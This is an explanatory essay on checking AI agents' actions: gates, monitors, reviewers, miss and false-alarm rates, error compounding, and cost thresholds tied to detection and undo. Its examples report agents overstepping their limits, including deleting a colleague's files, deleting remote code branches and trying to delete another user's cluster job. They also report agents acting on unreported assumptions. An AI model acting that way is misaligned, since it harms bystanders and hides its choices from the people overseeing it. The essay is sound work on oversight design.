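# Verifying the actions of AI agents when errors cannot be eliminated: error tolerance, detection and reversal

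## What it means to verify an agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which read or change things outside the model, such as files, databases, mail accounts and payment systems. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in early 2026 that agents could work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. Definitions vary in their details. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a Singapore government agency's guidance for organizations that deploy agents, instead describes features that agents commonly share. They plan and act with some independence, over multiple steps, toward a goal that a user sets.

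A reader can correct or ignore a mistake in a chatbot's text, but an agent's mistake has already changed something by the time anyone reads about it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws this contrast and gives the examples of a deleted record, a submitted form and a payment.

### A cleanup on shared storage

Suppose a research group keeps its data on shared storage, and one member, short of space, tells an agent to "clean up old experiment files". The agent lists the folders, checks the file dates, takes "old" to mean untouched for six months, deletes the files that fit and reports that the job is done. Some of the deleted files belong to a colleague, including raw measurements that the colleague has no other copy of. The storage system makes nightly backups and keeps deleted files for 30 days.

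Each tool call in that sequence, whether it lists a folder or deletes a file, is an action. The whole sequence, from the request to the closing report, is a run. The harness is the program around the model that carries out the tool calls and feeds the results back. Zhong, Liao and colleagues explain the term in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents misuse filesystems. The run record is the stored log of a run. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), each step in the record contains the model's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action that took place, and the result.

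A checker is any person, program or model that judges whether an action or result is acceptable. Examples include a user who clicks "approve", a ten-line script that blocks deletions from other people's folders, and a second language model that compares each command with the user's request.

### Where a check can act

A gate is a checker that decides before an action runs. It sees the proposed command, and usually the user's request, and it allows the command, blocks it or hands it to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, on the gate in its coding agent, includes a case similar to the file cleanup. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent used a pattern to select branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them. The gate's rules would block that command because the request was vague, the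 deletion was permanent, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this gate replaced the user's click as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026.

Only a gate can prevent the file from being deleted, but it relies on a prediction of what the action will do. The command "delete everything here older than 180 days" doesn't name any files, so nobody can tell from its text which ones it will delete. Zhong and colleagues similarly criticize filters that match command text, because different commands can have the same effect and one program can have different effects depending on its environment.

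During a run, a monitor can follow the agent's actions and stop it. The monitor can use the actions' real effects and detect patterns that no single command reveals. One deletion in the colleague's folder may look like a slip, but forty in a row suggest that the agent is mistaken about whose files these are. By the time that pattern is visible, however, the forty files have already been deleted. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends layers of control before actions, during execution and across steps, on the grounds that no single control can catch every issue.

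After the run ends, a reviewer can compare the storage with the previous night's backup and read the run record. This is the fullest evidence anyone will have, but it comes too late to prevent errors. The reviewer should not rely on the agent's closing report, since "removed 100 old experiment files" is true whether or not the colleague's measurements were among them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. A single pass-or-fail verdict also becomes less informative as the number of steps rises, a pattern that *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces through the research on long tasks.

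### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A miss, or false negative, is a bad action or result that the checker lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a good one that it flags or blocks. If an agent proposes deleting 100 files, ten of which someone still needs and the rest junk, a gate might examine each deletion. Allowing the deletion of a needed file would be a miss, and blocking the deletion of a junk file would be a false alarm.

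| | Someone needs the file (bad deletion) | Nobody needs the file (good deletion) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks the deletion | 8 (correct) | 9 (false alarms) | 17 |
| Gate allows the deletion | 2 (misses) | 81 (correct) | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of bad deletions that the gate lets through, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good deletions that it blocks, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The share of blocks that were mistaken is a separate measure, here 9 of 17, or more than half.

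Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. This gate classifies 89 of the 100 deletions correctly. A gate that approved every deletion would classify 90 correctly but would let the agent delete all ten needed files.

In practice the two rates trade off against each other, as Anthropic found with its own gate. A gate told to block anything doubtful will miss fewer bad actions but block more good ones. A gate that blocks every deletion will never miss a bad one, but it will also prevent the agent from freeing any storage.

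### Noticing an error and undoing it

The harm from an error that verification misses depends on how detectable the error is and how reversible the action is. Detectability is how likely someone is to notice an error, and how soon, given the evidence the system leaves. Reversibility is how fully someone can undo an action's effect, how much effort or money that takes, and how long it remains possible.

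*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of agents whose tools go wrong, separates failures that come with an error message from failures that come without one. If an agent deletes a file that a script reads every night, the script crashes and somebody investigates, but if it deletes the raw data behind a finished paper, nothing crashes. Agents can also make errors harder to notice by not reporting their assumptions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian observe that an agent that goes ahead despite uncertainty typically does so silently and leaves no log of the assumption it made. For example, a user who reads "removed old files" doesn't learn that the agent took "old" to mean six months.

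Partnership on AI classifies money transfers, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work inside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) as reversible. This is a reasonable first classification, but reversibility depends on the surroundings as well as the action. A deletion is final on a disk without backups, but can be undone for 30 days on the group's storage. Reading data can also do irreversible harm, because someone who has seen a leaked password can't be made to forget it.

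Detectability and reversibility are independent. Suppose the agent also empties a scratch disk that has no backup while a colleague's program is reading from it. The program crashes within a minute and the whole group knows, but an alarm would not have saved the files, because nothing can restore them. The raw measurements can be restored with one command for 30 days, but their owner does not open the folder until week six, so making the command easier to use would not have helped.

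The two properties are connected because a team can repair an error only if it notices and acts while the error can still be undone. For the measurements, either keeping the backup longer or noticing the error earlier would have been enough.

### Why no checker gets everything right

Some errors start with the request. "Clean up old experiment files" doesn't specify how old the files must be, whose they are, or whether to delete or archive them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which deals with harmless but incomplete instructions, describes how an agent given such a request must decide whether to act, on what, and how far to go. Users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a folder holds five files: two are trash, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup with the only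 copy of the credentials for a live system. An agent that deletes the backup along with the trash has completed the task, and it would pass a test that checks only whether the trash is gone.

That deletion is an out-of-scope action, meaning one that goes beyond what the user authorized even if it serves the user's goal. Anthropic distinguishes such overeager behavior from an honest mistake. The agent is overeager if it deletes the colleague's folder because the folder is large and in the way, and mistaken if it thinks the folder belongs to the user, though the storage looks the same afterwards in both cases.

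The agent should often ask the user before acting. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian set out three gaps that should make it pause: a missing detail (which folders?), a fact it cannot confirm (does the colleague have another copy?) and a lack of authority (may this user dispose of a colleague's data at all?). But an agent that asks about everything leaves every decision to the user, who may not know the answers either. A more capable model would make better guesses and choose better when to ask, but it still could not read a limit that nobody wrote down.

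A checker also needs a way to decide whether a result is acceptable, which software testers call a test oracle. An oracle is easy to write for a program that sorts a list. It is harder to write for an agent because, according to Huo and colleagues, the same request can have many equally acceptable results, and acceptability may depend on the context and on who is asking. Two careful people would clear the shared storage differently without either being wrong. Worse, whether a file was safe to delete depends partly on whether anyone will want it next year, which nobody can check today.

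Verifying an agent's actions also requires deciding what counts as an error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a step as an error only if it is a decision that changes something, was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and leads the task away from any path that could still solve it. By that definition, the loss of the measurements may not involve an error, because the dates didn't suggest that anyone needed them and the cleanup still succeeded. The study audits unsafe actions separately. The definition is fair to the agent, but the colleague might prefer one that counts the loss as an error.

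Finally, checkers also have faults. A wrong oracle can reject valid behavior or miss a defect, so testers have to test the oracle too. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends this point from ordinary software to agents. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tests a program that passes or fails an agent, in part by comparing the final state of a database with the state that a reference series of actions would have produced. The paper's method is to plant defects and see whether the program detects them.

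People make different errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes overseers who face more material than they can read, stop paying attention after too many approval prompts, and accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. Someone who has just approved sixty deletions of junk will probably approve the next deletion even if it is a mistake.

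Adding a second checker to review the first helps, but the second will also miss some errors and raise some false alarms. Testing before deployment can't eliminate the remaining errors either, because developers build agents to be flexible and nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions they might take. There is also no accepted standard for how much testing is enough, and even small error rates add up over a long run.

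### What remains to decide

Some risk remains after every precaution, and IMDA leaves each organization to decide whether that risk is tolerable. Whoever designs the checks then decides which errors to prevent, which to allow and repair, and how many to accept. The research group might block any deletion on the scratch disk or in another person's folder until the owner agrees. It might let the agent move everything else to a holding folder for 60 days, and accept a few requests a month to get something back. A rule that sets which actions go to a human and which proceed without one is an oversight policy. The group's error budget is the amount of failure it allows over a period before it slows down and repairs things.

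An imperfect checker can still verify an agent's actions, but it has to be compared with what users would do without it. Anthropic presents its gate as a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise let the agent run unchecked, but arguably a step back for those who would have carefully examined every command.

There are several kinds of evidence on these choices. Mathematical models show what follows from assumed error rates, and are only as good as those assumptions. In controlled tests, researchers know or plant the errors beforehand, so they can count how many were caught and how many were missed, but the settings are simpler than real work. Observation of live systems shows what agents and their users do with real files, but researchers usually lack a complete list of the true errors. Surveys record what teams say they do, and published guidance contains recommendations, but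 neither measures whether the practices work.

Incident reports can show things that benchmarks hold fixed, including what the user was told, when the user could have stopped the agent, and whether anyone could undo the result (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026). But public records are patchy on these points. They also omit errors that no one has noticed yet, and they can't provide an error rate because people don't file reports on successful runs.

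## Theory: how errors add up over many steps

The simplest model assumes that a task takes n steps, that every step has to be right, and that each one is right with the same probability p regardless of what came before. The whole run then succeeds with probability p^n. At p = 0.95, a ten-step run succeeds about 60% of the time and a fifty-step run about 8%. Raising p only delays the decline. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at p = 0.99 the probability of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

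The model fits only tasks in which a single wrong step spoils the result. If the agent in the storage cleanup lists the wrong folder, reading the dates correctly won't help, because they belong to the wrong files. If it misjudges one file in a hundred, the other 99 deletions may still be fine, and p^n is too harsh a measure of the outcome.

### Adding an imperfect checker

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, extends the model with a checker that examines every step and tries to repair whatever it flags. Four numbers describe this checker:

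- The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong steps that it flags (one minus the miss rate).
- The fix rate, r, is the share of those flagged errors that the repair puts right.
- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of right steps that it flags.
- The breakage rate, b, is the share of false alarms in which the "repair" damages a step that had been fine.

A step can end up right in two ways. Either it was right to begin with and no false alarm ruined it, which has probability p(1 − fb), or it was wrong and the checker caught and fixed it, which has probability (1 − p)cr. The new chance of getting a step right, p′, is the sum:

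p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The whole run now succeeds with probability (p′)^n. Checking helps only if p′ is larger than p, and subtracting p from both sides turns that into the break-even condition:

(1 − p)cr > pfb

The left side is the rate at which the checker repairs bad steps, and the right side is the rate at which it ruins good ones. The table shows two illustrative cases for a ten-step task at p = 0.95, using assumed rates.

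| | No checker | Checker without false alarms | Checker with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate c | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fix rate r | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False-alarm rate f | – | 0 | 0.10 |
| Breakage rate b | – | – | 0.20 |
| Chance that a step ends up right | 0.95 | 0.9575 | 0.9385 |
| Chance that all ten steps end up right | 60% | 65% | 53% |

The checker in the last column leaves the team worse off than having no checker, even though only one false alarm in five does any damage. This is because right steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate gives the checker many chances to spoil good work. With these catch, fix and breakage rates, the checker breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If the agent improves to p = 0.99, the break-even rate drops below 1%, so a checker that once helped could become harmful as the agent improves.

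Dastidar argues that per-step checking becomes more valuable as tasks get longer. This is true of the ratio between the success rates with and without the checker, but the difference between them rises and then falls. In the case without false alarms, the difference is 5 percentage points at ten steps, peaks at about 6 near twenty, and is below 4 by fifty, because by then most runs fail with or without the weak checker.

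The formula also measures only whether the steps end up right. A false alarm that breaks nothing doesn't change the result, even if somebody spent ten minutes dealing with it.

### What one company measured

Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of Leni, which makes an AI business analyst, and the paper reports Leni's test of its own product. No outside group has replicated the test. However, the paper gives a full count of what the checker caught and missed, which vendors rarely publish.

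The count comes from SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks with exact answers. After the agent edited a workbook, a separate program recalculated the formulas, and a small trained model compared the results with the task instructions. This check ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the resulting workbooks contained errors. The checker flagged eight of those, and the agent then repaired six. The checker raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks, so the underlying rate on such tasks is probably below about 1%.

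These are the catch rate of 0.20 and the fix rate of 0.75 in the table above. Leni measured them per finished task, and the table assumes they also apply per step. The paper also remarks that the six rescues match the formula's prediction. They had to match, because for a single check per task the formula multiplies 40/397 by 8/40 by 6/8, which cancels to 6/397, and the 6 is the same six rescues used to calculate the fix rate.

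The complete system scored 91.25%, 11 points above the public leaderboard's figure for the underlying model alone. The check accounted for 1.5 of those points, and the rest came from better prompts and the software around the model. Catching the 32 missed errors would add up to 8 points, while perfecting the repairs would add at most half a point.

Leni's data doesn't settle whether checking matters more on long tasks. Dastidar had believed that results on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research questions, showed that it does. The paper corrects an error in how the company had selected its GAIA scores, and now finds that the check added roughly one point over an estimated baseline. It describes the prediction that checking matters more on long tasks as untested.

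### Testing the independence assumption

Both formulas assume that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. Chen and colleagues call this a useful null model, a baseline to compare data with, and say that nobody has confirmed it as a law. Real runs deviate from it in both directions.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models, most of them older, on artificial tasks of varying length. A p^n curve, which assumes a constant accuracy p at each of n steps, described the decline in performance better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents seldom recovered after a first error. The curve can evidently have about the right shape even when its assumption of constant accuracy is wrong.

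*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that some models decline faster than p^n. Qwen3 30B, one of the ten models tested, solved 76% of short tasks. That predicts 33% on tasks four times as long, but it solved only 22%. The paper's full results weaken this evidence, because the same calculation puts eight of the ten models above the prediction on long tasks, some only slightly. The evidence is also weaker because the paper groups tasks by how long they take a person, which is a poor guide to the number of steps. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for coding tasks of similar length.

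Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, compared the two more directly by having 19 models attempt chains of up to 20 linked subtasks on simulated web services, and also attempt each subtask alone. Multiplying the separate success rates predicts that 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covers only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. Successful runs typically needed about 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask, so "20 steps" overstates what the agents had to get right. The rest plausibly reflects correlation, since a model that does well on the early part of a simulated service tends to do well on the later part too.

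Success can also exceed p^n when steps are independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 0.99 on half of a team's tasks and 0.91 on the other half, for an average of 0.95. Over fifty steps, about 60% of the easier tasks succeed and about 1% of the harder ones. Overall success is about 31%, four times the 8% predicted from the average. That prediction is far too low for the easier tasks and too high for the harder ones. Wan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by calculating their prediction separately for each model and each simulated service.

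### What two-sided outcomes mean for placing checks

Chen and colleagues think the evidence suggests that a run either goes fine or derails badly. Their main example is Vending-Bench, where an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over a very long run. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behavior and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to the model's context window filling up.

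The same per-step accuracy can produce very different numbers of failed runs, depending on whether the errors cluster. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of ten steps each and gets 50 of the 1,000 steps wrong. If the errors are independent, they fall in about 40 different runs, most of which contain just one. If ten runs go wrong halfway and every later step in them is wrong, all 50 errors fall in those ten runs and the other 90 succeed.

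In the first situation, a check is equally likely to find an error at any step, so the team has to cover all ten. In the second, a single check after step six would reach every derailed run, and stopping those runs there would prevent 40 of the 50 bad steps. Real runs don't all derail at the same step, and according to Chen and colleagues, nobody can yet reliably predict the trigger, so a team would have to check at intervals. Those checks should compare the agent's beliefs about the task, such as whose folder it is clearing, with the actual files and accounts. The team would still need a gate before any action that nobody can undo.

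*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a small model to show how much recovery could matter. In Wang and colleagues' model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error that the agent can still correct, or permanently failed. The probabilities are invented. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. The agent makes new errors at the same rate in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from noticing and correcting them.

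The checker's mistakes can also be dependent. The four-parameter model assumes that the checker has an independent chance of catching each error, but a checker that relies on the agent's own notes may accept the same false belief at many steps. Leni's tests provide weak evidence of this: when the model that had edited the spreadsheets also judged them, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. That was a single internal run, and the result doesn't separate the benefit of an independent checker from the benefit of one trained for the job.

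The kinds of error may also change as tasks lengthen. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs across web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks. Planning mistakes and lost information, such as forgotten constraints, became the main causes of failure on longer tasks, and the length at which agents broke down differed by domain. The share of errors that a check catches on short tasks may therefore not hold on long ones.

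The end of a run is worth checking under either pattern. Wan and colleagues found that in 77% of the failed runs on their 20-subtask chains, the agent had put the simulated service into the correct final state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Two of the simulated services accounted for nearly all of these cases, so the percentage may not apply to other work. But comparing the answer with the final state takes little effort, and it would have caught these errors, which no check on the actions could find.

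### The same task, run many times

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or unpredictably on all of them. Researchers measure this by running each task k times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If every run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then pass^k equals p^k. This has the same form as p^n, but k counts whole runs, while n counts steps within one run.

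Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, add a score for outcome consistency. For each task they take the success rate, double it, subtract one and square the result, and then they average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two imaginary agents with the same average show how far these measures can diverge:

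| | Agent A always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the other four | Agent B has a 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 60% | 99% |
| Five successes in five runs (pass^5) | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Real agents fall between the two. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier result for GPT-4o, now an old model, on simulated retail customer service. The model succeeded on 61% of single attempts, but it succeeded eight times out of eight only 25% of the time. That rate would have been about 2% if the chance of success had been 61% on every task, so the model must have been nearly perfect on some tasks and much worse on others.

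Newer models still show the problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. With only five runs per task, chance alone would raise agent B's measured score from 0.04 to about 0.23, so the low scores, if anything, overstate consistency. The study used only one agent design per benchmark, and another design might do better. Wan and colleagues found a similar split among their 19 models, whose scores differed by at most 7 points on pass@5 but by as much as 44 on pass^5.

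The two kinds of agent need different checks. For agent A, a team can write an oversight policy that sends only the four troublesome kinds of task to a person. No such policy works for agent B, so every run needs checking. Retries help agent B if a checker can recognize a good result and the failed attempts do no lasting damage. As Wan and colleagues point out, an agent that changes live systems can't retry without consequences. Rerunning agent A doesn't help, even as a check, because five matching results may all contain the same mistake.

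## Theory: weighing a missed error against a false alarm

The break-even formula in the previous section ignores false alarms that only waste time, but a team has to count them when deciding how strict to make a gate. If the team can measure the harm from misses and false alarms in the same unit, it can use a simple rule to set the strictness.

### The cost threshold

Let q be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, C_miss the cost of allowing a harmful action, and C_false the cost of blocking a good one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the action then has an expected cost of q × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false. Blocking is cheaper when

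(1 − q) × C_false < q × C_miss

which rearranges to

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The standard source is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which also accounts for the harms or benefits of correct decisions. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1%, so the gate should block even an action that is 99% likely to be harmless. Elkan points out that a bank can likewise rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

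The threshold can differ from one action to the next. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. Likewise, a gate should block the deletion of a whole folder on less evidence than the deletion of one file.

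C_false depends on what happens after a block. If the action goes to a person for review, they spend time on it whether it was good or bad. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models this case and sets the threshold at the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong action. This is nearly the same as the first formula's threshold when misses are very costly, but when a miss costs four times as much as a review, it is 25% rather than 20%. Anthropic's gate returns its refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. If every block ended the session, C_false would be much higher and the gate would have to be more lenient.

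### What detection and undo are worth

C_miss depends on what happens after a miss. Let d be the probability that somebody notices the error in time, and u the probability that the undo then works. The expected cost of a miss is

C_miss = d·u × (cost of restoring) + (1 − d·u) × (full harm)

Suppose that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, permanently losing the colleague's measurements does 999, and having to restore them from a backup does 10. The table shows how the threshold changes with d and u.

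| | d | u | C_miss | Block if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No undo | any | 0 | 999 | 0.10% |
| Good undo, people notice every error | 1 | 0.95 | 59 | 1.7% |
| Good undo, people notice 90% of errors | 0.9 | 0.95 | 153 | 0.65% |
| Good undo, people notice 60% of errors | 0.6 | 0.95 | 435 | 0.23% |
| Perfect undo, people notice 60% of errors | 0.6 | 1 | 406 | 0.25% |

A good undo lets the team accept more than 16 times as much risk per action if people notice every error, but little more than twice as much if they notice only 60%. Perfecting the undo barely helps at 60% detection, because the unnoticed 40% of errors alone add about 400 units to C_miss. Raising detection from 60% to 90% nearly triples the risk the team can accept per action.

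The formula gives no value to noticing an error that can't be undone, but in practice someone who notices a bad deletion can at least stop the agent from making more. It also ignores that delay can make the data harder to restore, for example if other people have since built on the damaged data. The team also needs d for the errors that get past the gate. A deletion that passes the gate because it appears harmless may appear harmless to people too, in which case a value of d measured on obvious errors will be too high.

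### When harmful actions are rare

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. Suppose also that the gate has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, the rates Anthropic measured for its own gate. It will block about 40 of the 9,990 good actions and about 8 of the 10 harmful ones. About five out of six blocks are therefore mistakes, even though the gate blocks only one good action in 250.

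This gate can still be well worth having. If the loss from a miss, C_miss, is 999 units, the total loss is 9,990 units without the gate and about 1,740 with it. If good detection and undo have reduced C_miss to 59, the gate still cuts the total from about 590 to 140. It stops being worthwhile only when a miss does less harm than about five false alarms.

But people may not tolerate such a ratio. Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In the paper's hypothetical network, 20 of the million log records each day come from intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on one normal record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are. Axelsson expected the security officer to learn to ignore such alarms, and cited research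 on power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Anthropic's gate partly avoids this problem because the agent handles most of the blocks itself.

False alarms also accumulate over a run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps, if the steps are independent. Under the same assumption, a 0.4% rate per action gives a 33% chance of at least one in a run with 100 checked actions. A team budgeting for interruptions per task therefore can't rely on the per-action rate alone.

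Rarity also changes what a checker's score means. Harmful actions usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of real work, and Elkan gives a formula to correct for this. Suppose half the actions in a test set are harmful, and the checker gives one action a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1, which is accurate for that set. In real work where one action in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. With the costs in the table, the gate should block that action if there is no undo and allow it if people notice every error. The correction assumes that harmful actions look the same in the test as in real work, and that harmless ones do too.

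### One checker, different settings

Anthropic's gate has two stages. A quick filter examines each action, and a slower review reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The filter alone has a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. In the example of 10,000 actions, using only the filter would block about 810 more good actions than using both stages, and stop about one more harmful one. The filter alone is therefore better only if a miss is worse than about 780 false alarms. It would suit the storage system without an undo, where a miss is as bad as 999 false alarms, but not the one with an undo and 60% detection, where a miss is as bad as 435. The figure of 780 is very rough, because Anthropic measured both miss rates on only 52 harmful actions.

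OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about a checker that reviews code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a model that reads proposed changes to a codebase, known as pull requests, and comments on possible bugs. They want comments that maximize

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the loss that a correct comment prevents. C_human verification is the effort of checking the comment, which the developer spends whether or not it is right. Setting the expression to zero shows that a comment is worth posting when

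P(correct) > (C_human verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

If checking does 2 units of harm, a false alarm does 3 more and the bug would have done 20, the reviewer should comment when it is at least 22% sure the bug is real. If the comment would prevent only 1 unit of harm, the threshold is above 100%, so the reviewer should stay silent even when it is certain. This fits the post's remark that pointing out a typo in a personal research notebook may do more harm than good.

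For the deployed reviewer, OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall (the share of real bugs it catches) in return for higher precision (the share of its comments that are right). It reasoned that developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms, and an unused tool catches no bugs. Developers can adjust the balance through written instructions, which range from asking for only the most critical problems to asking for every possible finding.

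During training, by contrast, a false alarm is preferable to a missed bug. Automated checks score the code that a model writes, and the model learns from the scores. A false alarm takes up no developer's time, while a missed bug may earn the model a reward. False alarms can still do harm, since a model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive check may write overcautious or stilted code. Training checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one verifier for both jobs risks failure in both.

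By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests by people. Inside OpenAI, 52.7% of comments led to a change, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive.

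These figures are only rough evidence of precision, because developers sometimes follow a wrong comment or ignore a right one, and may misjudge whether a comment is right. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the post's lead author recalled dismissing a comment on some old code, then discovering after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. The deployment figures don't measure recall, because nobody has a list of the bugs the reviewer missed.

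### Where expected cost falls short

Applying the rule requires a probability of harm, but AI models estimate their own error rates poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or pass the decision to a person. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it passed decisions to a person. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, but in individual conditions its estimate of its own accuracy ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

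Their proof that expected cost rises with the size of such a bias is especially worrying for low thresholds. A gate with a 0.1% threshold that underestimates every risk by one percentage point will block only actions whose true risk is above 1.1%. The models in the study were right about 75–80% of the time, so the study provides no direct evidence of how well they can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same threshold to security alerts and partly remedies the problem by also escalating alerts just below it when the model is very uncertain.

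The penalties for each kind of error are also guesses. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) set a penalty of 50 for allowing the most dangerous actions and 1 for interrupting a person over a safe one. The policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person. Turan acknowledges that the 50:1 ratio drives this result, but the test set must contribute too. Turan labelled two-thirds of its 125 actions as needing approval or a block, a far higher share than a gate would normally face.

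C_false also changes if reviewers tire. Turan simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 reviews. Sending 64% of actions to this reviewer let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending every action let through 57%. The simulation assumes this fatigue, so it can show that more review might let through more dangerous actions, but not how much review would have that effect with real people.

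Expected cost also doesn't account for how losses are distributed. Suppose two oversight policies are each used for 1,000 runs. Under the first, 100 runs lose 10 units each. Under the second, one run loses 1,000 units. Both lose an average of 1 unit per run, so the rule ranks them equally. A research group that could absorb the small losses but would have to close after the large one should prefer the first. Most short trials of the second policy will also show no losses, because only one run in 1,000 has one.

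Another difficulty arises when the person who sets the threshold doesn't bear the losses from missed errors. The user who wants storage space suffers from false alarms, but a miss harms the colleague. If the user counts only 9 of the colleague's 999 units of loss, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 10%. This could easily happen. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name on a shared cluster, which could have been someone else's. Counting the colleague's loss in full would correct the threshold, but enough minutes saved for the user could still outweigh the colleague's data, even though the colleague never agreed to that exchange.

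### Setting a ceiling instead

A team that can't quantify the harm from a missed error can instead limit the miss rate. In Neyman–Pearson classification, the team considers only checkers whose miss rate is below a chosen ceiling and picks the one with the fewest false alarms (*How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers*, 2020). *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that the harm from errors is often hard to quantify. According to *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022), practitioners can find a ceiling easier to interpret and choose than a set of weights for different errors. A team short of reviewers can instead cap false alarms and catch as many errors as possible within that cap, as Gao does.

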